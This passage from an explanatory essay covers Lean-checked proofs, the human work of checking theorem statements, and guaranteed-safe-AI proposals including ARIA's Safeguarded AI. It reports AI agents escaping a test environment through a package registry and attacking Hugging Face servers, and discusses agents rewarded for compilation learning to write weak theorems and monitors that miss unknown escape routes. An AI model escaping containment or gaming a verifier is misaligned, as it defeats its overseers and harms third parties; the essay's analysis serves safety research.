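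That account comes from *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), whose own benchmark starts from existing software. An agent receives a Python program with its documentation and tests, and must write a Lean version with theorems and proofs. It can revise its work in response to Lean's error messages. The latest edition has 884 tasks, but the main scores cover only some of them.

Miranda and colleagues score an agent on whether its Lean file compiles, whether its theorems have complete proofs, and how much of the reference theorems its own theorems cover. They multiply the three scores and take the cube root, so that strength in one area can't hide a serious weakness in another. An agent that scored 1, 1 and 0.1 would receive about 0.46, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.7.

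Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral v2 scored 0.10. Every file from the first two agents compiled, but their theorems covered very little of what the human curators considered important. On a scale from 0 to 1, coverage was at most 0.105 for those two, and no agent exceeded 0.156.

These coverage figures come partly from a language model acting as a judge. Miranda and colleagues use a proof that one theorem implies another where they can, and the judge's estimate otherwise. They reject grading by tests alone because a computer can't evaluate some theorems on examples. The judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with ratings by five people at first, and 0.70 after they calibrated the judge and tested it on separate tasks, but the rank correlation was only about 0.32. The estimates are therefore better evidence that coverage is generally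 low than that one specification is better than another. Training would depend on comparing specifications, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem.

The reference answers also have defects. They scored about 0.72 on the benchmark's measure of whether they pass their own tests and have complete proofs.

Low coverage is not in itself reward hacking, since the evaluation did not train the agents to write weak theorems. They may not have known which properties mattered. But if a developer rewarded an agent for compiling its file and proving its theorems, without measuring coverage, the agent could learn to write weak theorems, much as the *Re:Form* model learned to write weak specifications.

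An agent that infers the specification from the existing Python program may treat a mistake that the program's tests miss as intended behaviour. It could then write a Lean version with the same mistake and prove that version correct. To notice the mistake, a reader would need a source other than the code for what the program was supposed to do.

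## How much people still have to check after a proof is accepted

Moving risk from a proof to its statement can be a large improvement if the statement is short enough for people to inspect, and it is often far shorter than the proof. Without machine checking, a referee has to follow every page of a 100-page proof. Once Lean has checked the proof, the referee can read just the theorem and the definitions it uses. Many other theorems rely on the same definitions and the same Lean kernel.

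### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best example so far. It fills 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Someone who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. The hypothesis itself takes one sentence:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

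Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The formal statement excludes s = 1 because ζ is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

A reader also has to know that mathlib's ζ is the usual function, but can check this without unfolding its definition. Mathlib contains proofs that ζ(s) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two facts determine the value of ζ at every point except s = 1.

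The statement also predates the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, along with a Lean proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. In December 2025, Elliot Glazer wrote in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) that he thought people had thoroughly scrutinised the statement.

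On 21 November 2026, a day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative. They certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" and said the code's only direct dependency is mathlib, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people had rebuilt the code without errors. Two independent comparison tools had confirmed that the theorem matched mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.

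The communities also ran several proof checkers, including Lean's official kernel, on an inert export of the proof. They said two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that neither can accept an incorrect proof. Such a guarantee would go further than lean4lean's unfinished soundness proof, but it would still rest on assumptions about Lean's logic.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. Every file compiled and passed Lean's kernel. The five main theorems, including a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over 3. Lean4lean at first reached its computation limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

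*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two of his checks, the official kernel's run on the complete export and an end-to-end check, were still running on 22 November. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the checkers that examined the proof, and the news reports don't explain the discrepancy. Since several other checkers had accepted the whole export, the unfinished runs leave little doubt.

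People had only begun to read the argument. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, released a draft explanation of its methods. Alpöge said he was presenting the proof before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The following week, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

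The same article claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This is slightly too strong, because a contradiction in Lean's logic or a mistake in mathlib's definitions could also lead every checker to accept a wrong result. But much other mathematics depends on the same logic and definitions, so many people have reason to find such a mistake. For this theorem, the case for moving the risk from the proof to the definitions and trusted software is very good.

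### What OpenAI's releases leave to read

Most new theorems don't have a statement that other people wrote years earlier. OpenAI's mathematical releases in 2026 are more typical, and OpenAI changed how it checked them during the year.

In May, an OpenAI model settled the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI sent the proof privately to mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 1 August, the company published ten more results in a 249-page document. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument in Lean.

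The August repository is fairly easy to inspect. One file lists twelve main theorems, with each one's name, location and axioms. The ten main Lean files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`, and the repository includes challenge files for rechecking the proofs with Comparator. As noze points out, a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. The file listing the theorems gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so it doesn't record that any person checked whether those statements match the manuscripts.

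The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation at that point. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had formal proofs and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems.

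Kang and Kim report that the October catalogue of formalisations lists its review status as unchecked. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release hadn't endorsed the findings either, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

One of these formalisations shows why someone has to compare them with the manuscripts. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the manuscript HyperbolicObstruction requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits the requirement that it be two-dimensional. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission, but a reader who saw only that the result had a Lean proof would not know about it.

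An omission like this can make a theorem stronger or weaker. Dropping "two-dimensional" from a theorem that every two-dimensional complex has some property makes it more general, but dropping it from a theorem that a two-dimensional complex with some property exists makes it easier to prove. Only someone who reads the manuscript can tell whether the difference matters.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show how a model found it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. A valid proof is good evidence for the theorem however it was found, but weaker evidence about what the model can do alone.

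### What people check once and what they check every time

The gain from proof checking depends on how often people have to repeat each remaining check. They can check a kernel once for all the proofs it will handle, and a library definition once for all the theorems that use it. But they have to check each new statement, including any definitions written for it. If the theorem concerns a real machine or program, they also have to check how well the mathematics describes it for each deployment.

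Let K be the hours people spend checking the kernel and L the hours they spend on the library's definitions. Let S be the average time for a new statement and its new definitions, and M the time for a deployment. For N results and D deployments, the total is

K + L + N × S + D × M.

The length of the proofs doesn't appear in this formula, which is the main advantage of machine checking. Without a proof checker, the total would also include N × P, where P is the average time a person takes to verify a proof.

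Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kernel and library together take 20,000 hours to check, each new statement takes 2 hours, and there are no deployments.

| Results | Hours per result for the kernel and library | Hours per result for the statement | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 20,200 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2 | 2,020,000 |

As models produce more proofs, the time spent on shared checks becomes almost negligible per proof, while the time spent checking statements grows in proportion to the number of results. At the same two hours each, a million results would need about 1,000 years of full-time reading, so the number of statements is a bigger problem than the length of proofs. A release the size of October's, with roughly 156 formalised results, is still manageable, since one person could check it in about eight weeks.

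People have to check the shared parts, such as the kernel and library definitions, more than once because they change. Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in the summer of 2026, and each new version of the kernel can introduce new ones. But many people share the work and benefit from every correction. More than 9,000 GitHub repositories depend on Lean, according to slides from Lean (2026).

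Writing a formal proof is also getting much faster. Claude completed its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). As proofs are written faster, people have more theorem statements to read.

In training, a developer can check a statement once and use it for every attempt at the theorem. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at each of 1,000 theorems, Lean checks ten million proofs but people need to read only 1,000 statements. If the model also writes new statements during training, each of those needs its own check.

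People have to check each deployment separately. If two hospitals install the same verified controller on different pumps, someone has to compare the mathematical model with each pump. They have to do it again whenever the hardware changes, even if every proof remains valid.

### Long definitions and tired readers

A theorem's definitions can take much longer to read than the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated using only definitions that mathlib already had, but research often introduces new concepts. Noze's count of twelve statements is a minimum, because a reader must also check any definitions that the August project added.

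Software can help find the definitions that people need to check. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem from a project on Brownian motion, a kind of random movement. The theorem depends on 227 other declarations. A tool called Lean Compass cut these to 14 that a person needs to inspect, mainly by leaving out those that matter only to the proof. Someone still has to understand all 14, because an error in any of them can change what the theorem means.

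A case from FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning, shows how easy such an error is to miss. One of its theorems concerned a quantity that changes randomly over time. It was meant to assume that each change becomes known only after it happens, and that its average, given everything known beforehand, is zero. In an early version, the definition of what was known at each step mistakenly included the upcoming change. The average of a known number is the number itself, so every change had to be zero, and the theorem applied only to quantities that never change. The theorem's own text could still look standard, because the mistake was in that definition.

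Comparator would not have caught this unless someone had already written a correct version to compare against. Mathlib had an independent version of the Riemann hypothesis, but there may be none for a new theorem whose author also invents its concepts.

Ordinary peer review gives some protection against faulty definitions. A referee who follows a proof about random changes would probably notice that every change was zero, even if the definition had seemed fine at first. When a machine checks the proof, nobody has to follow the argument, so people lose this chance to notice that the theorem is about the wrong thing. Some of the time saved should therefore go into testing the definitions, for example by proving that they allow a familiar case.

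Readers also get tired, and they are tempted to skim when most statements are correct. If one statement in fifty is wrong, a reader who checks 1,000 and catches 90% of the errors will still approve two of the 20 wrong ones. That may be acceptable in a library that people can correct later, but in a training run, a model can earn rewards from those two statements until somebody notices.

AI models also miss errors when they check whether a Lean statement matches the original claim. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, giving each model the ordinary mathematical claim, the Lean version and the definitions the Lean version depended on. The two versions differed in meaning in 110 cases, but the team had searched the projects' histories for likely problems, so this is not an estimate of how common such errors are. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 82.7% of cases right.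 Its published scores imply that it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 good translations.

Even those figures may be too favourable. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, wrote the first answer key, and a person reviewed only the cases that Astra marked as uncertain. If both models made the same mistake, the key could count it as correct.

Some Lean projects have begun to rely on language models for review because human reviewers can't keep up. Lean Pool, a library for work outside mathlib's scope, replaces mathlib's human review with automatic rules and language models so that it can grow faster. In Tau Ceti, another library, AI reviewers are told to look for wrong translations, vacuous statements and "pushing around the lump in the carpet". Model review is a sensible way to find problems early, but a definition that only models have reviewed deserves less trust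 than one that mathematicians have used for years, even though a Lean file can import either with one line.

### Standards for claimed proofs of open problems

Lean users were discussing what to require of such proofs well before the Riemann announcement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells people who think they have a proof to put it in a project that records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that others can compile it independently. It then covers whether the project compiles and whether Lean is really checking the proof.

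In December 2025 Rute went further, proposing clear guidance for anyone claiming to have proved a well-known theorem, more testing of Comparator before it was needed, and agreed targets in the form of challenge files, which play the same role as SafeVerify's target files. He wanted these files to import nothing beyond mathlib, so that readers could see exactly what a claimant had to prove. He didn't rule out extra axioms, since a proof might need an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he warned that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

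Glazer suggested a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and learn whether it compiled and used only the standard axioms. Timothy Chow, another participant, thought people should first say what kind of adversary they had in mind. A government trying to pass off a weak code as secure has far more resources than a person who refuses to admit a mistake, and an AI model that is good at finding subtle bugs is a third kind of adversary.

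Others were more worried about honest mistakes. Boris Alexeev called wrong formal statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Formal Conjectures, a shared collection of open problems in Lean, asks contributors to link each statement to its source and invites corrections. But Joseph Myers noted that the project had over 4,000 lines of supporting material that wasn't yet in mathlib. He wanted more of these definitions moved into mathlib, with enough basic theorems about each one to show that it means what people intend.

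The Riemann proof met nearly all these standards. It had an agreed target in mathlib, no extra axioms and several independent checks. The tools had also improved quickly. In an earlier thread by Rute about large AI-generated projects, a participant noted that SafeVerify could handle only single files. The Riemann proof had more than 175,000 files. Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check a result before they announce it. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on fluid equations, held back one of their results because its Lean check hadn't finished, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

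Chow distinguished famous conjectures from ordinary research papers, whose formal statements are harder to check. He said an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matched an arbitrary lemma in a preprint, even with the author's help. He suggested leaving that problem for later, but it applies to most of what models now produce.

Authors can make the comparison easier by saying exactly what they checked. AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). The human author reports reading the main text in full, reviewing the proofs in the appendix, and checking the main Lean definitions and statements. The project's guide gives the Lean name for each numbered definition and proof step, and lists the places where the formal version differs from the text, so a referee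 can start there.

*On the number of elite primes* (2026), a paper about a special class of prime numbers, shows why a referee still has to read the theorems. Its 110 Lean theorems use only the three standard axioms, but some of them assume known results or consequences of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in their statements. An axiom report doesn't show these assumptions, though the paper discloses them. Alpöge's proof doesn't automatically remove the assumed consequences, because someone still has to prove in Lean that they follow from the hypothesis.

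## Guaranteed safe AI and what its guarantees depend on

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety, or with mathematical limits on their risk. A proof that an AI system is safe is useful only if the mathematics describes the real system and its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family and argued that dangerous AI systems will need it. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

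Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system that could do great harm. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

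### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Under the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a system's safety guarantee comes from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

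Under the definition, the specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that a violation never happens or an upper limit on its probability. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen.

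The world model lets people state guarantees about outcomes as well as outputs. Without one, a developer could prove that a chatbot's answers never exceed 500 words, but not that nobody will be harmed by following them, because that depends on what people do with the answers and what happens next.

As with Lean's kernel, it doesn't matter how the AI system found a plan if the verifier can approve it.

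Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Weak options | Intermediate options | Strongest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (Levels 0–5) | No model, or a learned simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physics, or a specification that covers every possible world |
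| Specification (Levels 0–7) | No specification, or human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, or logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Hand-written rules for broad safety properties, or a full account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (Levels 0–10) | No guarantee, or improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

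"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at Level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A machine-checkable formal proof is at Level 9. But a Level 9 verifier combined with a Level 1 world model would show only that the system is safe inside a simulation that nobody understands. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

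Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both the world model and the specification are hard to get right. Even a perfect theory of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to learn from observation. Developers writing a specification often have to replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure. The measure may track harm well until a capable system starts optimising it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable for such a system. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further once it has done so.

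One reply that proponents of guaranteed safe AI give to the worry that the world is too complex to model is unconvincing. They point out that the most alarming scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and infer that if AI can do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a plan succeeds if the planner predicts one course of events correctly, while a safety guarantee has to cover every course of events that could cause harm.

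They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model, where regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

### Why passing tests doesn't establish safety

In a November 2026 preprint, Kang and Kim compare two events at OpenAI that year. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. In October, OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts.

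In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a program checked whether each one worked. One valid proof shows that a theorem is provable, and one working attack shows that a system is unsafe. But no number of failed attacks shows that the system is safe, because the next one might succeed. In logic, a Σ₁ statement is a claim that some candidate passes a check, and a Π₁ statement is a claim that every candidate passes or that every candidate fails. The preprint's title, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, refers to this distinction.

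A better model finds attacks sooner but doesn't remove this difference. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic procedure that tries a limited number of attacks on each program, and calls the program safe if they all fail, will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model that suggests the attacks. A real computer has limited memory, so checking every state it can reach is possible in principle, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

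Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, which leaves out the statistical value of tests. A self-driving car with a fault that causes an average of one accident per million miles has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without an accident, but only about a 5% chance of completing three million. Three million accident-free miles are therefore good evidence that the accident rate is below one per million miles, provided that driving conditions stay the same.

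Attackers deliberately create conditions that nobody tested. In July, OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape from an environment that the company had tested and validated.

A proof can cover untested inputs too, as long as four things are true:

- The verifier is sound.
- The theory behind the proof is consistent, which is enough to make a proved claim of the form "this never happens" true.
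- The definitions are adequate, so the formal specification says what people mean by safety.
- The model fits the deployed system, so the real system can't do anything that the model leaves out.

The July escape shows how the fit can fail. The test environment had a package registry, a service that supplies software to programs. The tests treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests from the server. Kang and Kim point out that a proof of safety for the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

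Proofs in pure mathematics have the first three dependencies but not the fourth. A theorem about the Riemann zeta function needs a sound checker, a consistent theory and the right definition of the function, but there is no physical zeta function that might behave differently from the one in Lean's library. A theorem about a computer's registry also depends on a complete description of a real machine, and the only way to check that the description is complete is to examine the machine.

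Trusting the verifier of a mathematical proof includes trusting the physical computer it ran on, but other people can repeat the check on different machines. Repeating the check doesn't test how well a model fits a deployed system.

### A heater with a valid proof

A simple controller shows how each dependency can fail. Suppose the water in a tank must never exceed 80 °C. Once a minute, the controller reads a sensor. If the reading is 77 or lower, it turns the heater on for the next minute, and otherwise it turns the heater off. The world model makes three assumptions:

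- The reading, r, is within 1 degree of the true temperature, T.
- With the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees in a minute.
- With the heater off, the temperature doesn't rise.

If the water starts at 80 °C or below, it stays there.

1. Suppose r ≤ 77. Then T ≤ 78, and a minute of heating brings the water to 80 °C at most.
2. Suppose r > 77. Then the heater is off, so T doesn't rise and stays at or below 80 °C.

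Every minute that begins with T ≤ 80 therefore ends with T ≤ 80, and by induction this is true forever. A property that every step preserves, like T ≤ 80 here, is called an invariant. According to Kang and Kim, safety proofs usually rely on one, because it lets a finite proof cover an unlimited number of steps.

The table changes one dependency at a time. The examples for the verifier and the theory need a false claim to prove, so they also assume that a programmer typed 79 instead of 77 as the limit for turning on the heater.

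| What fails | What happens | Status of the proof | Hottest the water can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The tank behaves as the model describes | Valid, with a true conclusion | 80 °C |
| The verifier | A bug lets it accept a bad proof that the mistyped controller is safe | Invalid but accepted | 82 °C |
| The theory | A contradictory axiom makes the same false claim provable | Follows the rules, with a false conclusion | 82 °C |
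| The definitions | T stands for the average temperature, but water beside the heating element is 15 degrees hotter | Valid, with a true conclusion about the average | 95 °C beside the element |
| The fit | Limescale makes the sensor read 4 degrees too low | Valid, with a true conclusion about the model | 83 °C |

A better checker would reject the bad proof, a strict list of axioms would exclude the contradiction, and an engineer reading the specification carefully might ask where T applies in the tank, but none of these measures would reveal the limescale.

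Other changes to the tank have similar effects. If readings arrive a minute late, the water can reach 82 °C. If the heater's switch sticks in the "on" position, the controller can't stop the water from boiling. The proof remains correct in each case because it doesn't apply to the changed tank.

### Whether the world is too complicated to model

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such gaps will keep the proposal from working against the most important threats. His first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

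Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the total risk to software. On those figures, removing every software fault would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

He also uses self-driving cars as a test of what is currently possible. Their developers have spent heavily on safety and have strong reasons to want a proof that their cars won't crash. They verify some properties of the models inside the cars but can't offer such a proof.

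Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats involve people, whose bodies and minds are far harder to model than a car. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson doubts that advanced AI will solve these problems before it is too late.

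A commenter on Dickson's essay argues that he addresses a much harder problem than the one Dalrymple and colleagues want to solve. They suggest, for example, DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification for such a machine could be a list of forbidden sequences. The proof would need to show that the machine rejects every order containing one of them, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

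This defends the narrow proposal well, but Dalrymple and colleagues also describe the harder one that Dickson discusses, in which an AI system would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. That would require much of the biology Dickson considers out of reach. The list is feasible because it requires less, but it provides no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

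### Conservative models, probabilities and monitoring

A world model can be useful without making precise predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. For example, a self-driving car's model might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second.

Conservative assumptions limit what the system can do. In the heater example, an engineer could protect against limescale by assuming that the sensor may be wrong by up to 5 degrees. The controller would have to stop heating at readings above 73 instead of 77. With an accurate sensor, the water would never get hotter than 75 °C, whereas the original controller could heat it to 79 °C. That may be acceptable for a water tank, but a car that allowed for every possible movement by every pedestrian might never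 leave a busy car park. Someone also still has to check the limits that a conservative model assumes, since a runner could exceed 3 metres per second.

Another option is to put a number on the chance that the model is wrong. Dickson believes most advocates want guarantees of no failures at all, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also accepts limits on probability. They give a simple example. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

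(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The heater takes one step per minute, or 525,600 in a year. The guarantee for a year is only about 59% if ε is one in a million, but about 99.95% if ε is one in a billion.

ε is hard to determine because the proof can't supply it. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in a billion minutes, engineers would need about three billion minutes without a failure. That is about 5,700 years with one tank, or 5.7 years with a thousand. Even then, the result would apply only to tanks that age in the same way as the ones tested. For a system under attack, ε may not be stable, since an attacker who discovers a gap in the model can use it every time. Dickson is therefore right that many guarantees about the physical world will depend on estimates, even if the verifier works perfectly.

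Developers can also check the model while the system is running. If each of two sensors is within 1 degree of the true temperature, their readings can't differ by more than 2 degrees. A larger difference means at least one of the world model's assumptions has failed, and a monitor can turn the heater off. If one sensor reads 4 degrees low and the other works properly, the difference is at least 3 degrees, so this monitor would detect the limescale. It would miss limescale that had built up equally on both sensors.

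Detecting a problem helps only if there is time to reach a safe state. Turning off a heater is usually safe, but turning off the controller of a moving car isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe state. The proof is then easier because it covers fewer steps, and engineers get regular chances to clean the sensor.

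Monitoring has the same weakness that Kang and Kim identify in the July escape. A monitor can block only what passes through it, so it can't block a route out of the system that its designers didn't know about.

### Whether the proposal only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, gave feedback on Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he stressed that he likes formal verification but said of their framework that "you've just moved it around a bit". Its supporters still have to convince him that the world model matches the world and that the verifier is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't happen.

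These approaches overlap more than his remark suggests. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating software from one language to another, the world model includes a threat model that states what an attacker can do. A proof then shows that the software resists every attack of the listed kinds, which threat modelling alone can't do. But the list still has to be complete, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof can't help with that.

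He also argues that AI models themselves are far too large for formal tools. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Some proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers to simplify the problem, but he considers their conclusions irrelevant because real computers round.

Developers can avoid this problem by verifying a gate between the AI and the world instead of the AI itself. Suppose an AI model decides when to heat the tank, but a simple switch turns the heater off whenever the reading is above 77. The earlier proof still works, because it uses only that rule and the three assumptions about the tank. It covers every decision the AI could make, including deliberately bad ones, as long as the AI can't interfere with the switch or the sensor. This works for a heater because turning it off is always safe. Designing a gate for an AI that writes software or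 gives advice is much harder, because the gate has to recognise harmful outputs.

Tegmark prefers to replace the neural network. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that extracted the learned algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. His team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people will still use some systems they can't verify this way.

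### How the UK's Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its actions. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on quantitative safety guarantees for the programme's applications.

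ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI for modelling and verification, but it cancelled that part of the programme in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work into tools for writing and checking formal models.

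ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the round was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. The existing projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains.

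Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still building and testing its open-source toolkit, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

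ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to critics like Dickson. But the new focus avoids many of the difficulties he described. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between critical systems such as power grids. A world model for a firewall has to describe data, software and attackers' access, but not human cells or a whole economy.

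Earlier evidence also suggests that proofs can help with this kind of problem. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood long attempts by teams of attackers to break into real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. Verifying the components took a great deal of work, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce it.

Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems. Her plan has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers how all three behave together. She also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is developing ways for people to examine them.

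Some of that trust has to pass between organisations. Suppose a power company buys a verified firewall. It can check the proof itself, but it also needs evidence that the proof is about the firewall it received, not an earlier version or a different product. Ammann suggests building on existing methods for securing software supply chains and on cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing confidential. These could help show that the company has installed the software named in the certificate. The company's engineers would still have to check whether any connection in its network bypasses the firewall.

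## Using the same verifier for training and for assurance

A company that buys a verified firewall sees one certificate, but the developer may already have run the same verifier millions of times to train the model that wrote the firewall and to choose among the versions it produced. How much assurance the certificate provides depends partly on that earlier use.

### Reward, filter and evidence

Developers can use a verifier in three ways:

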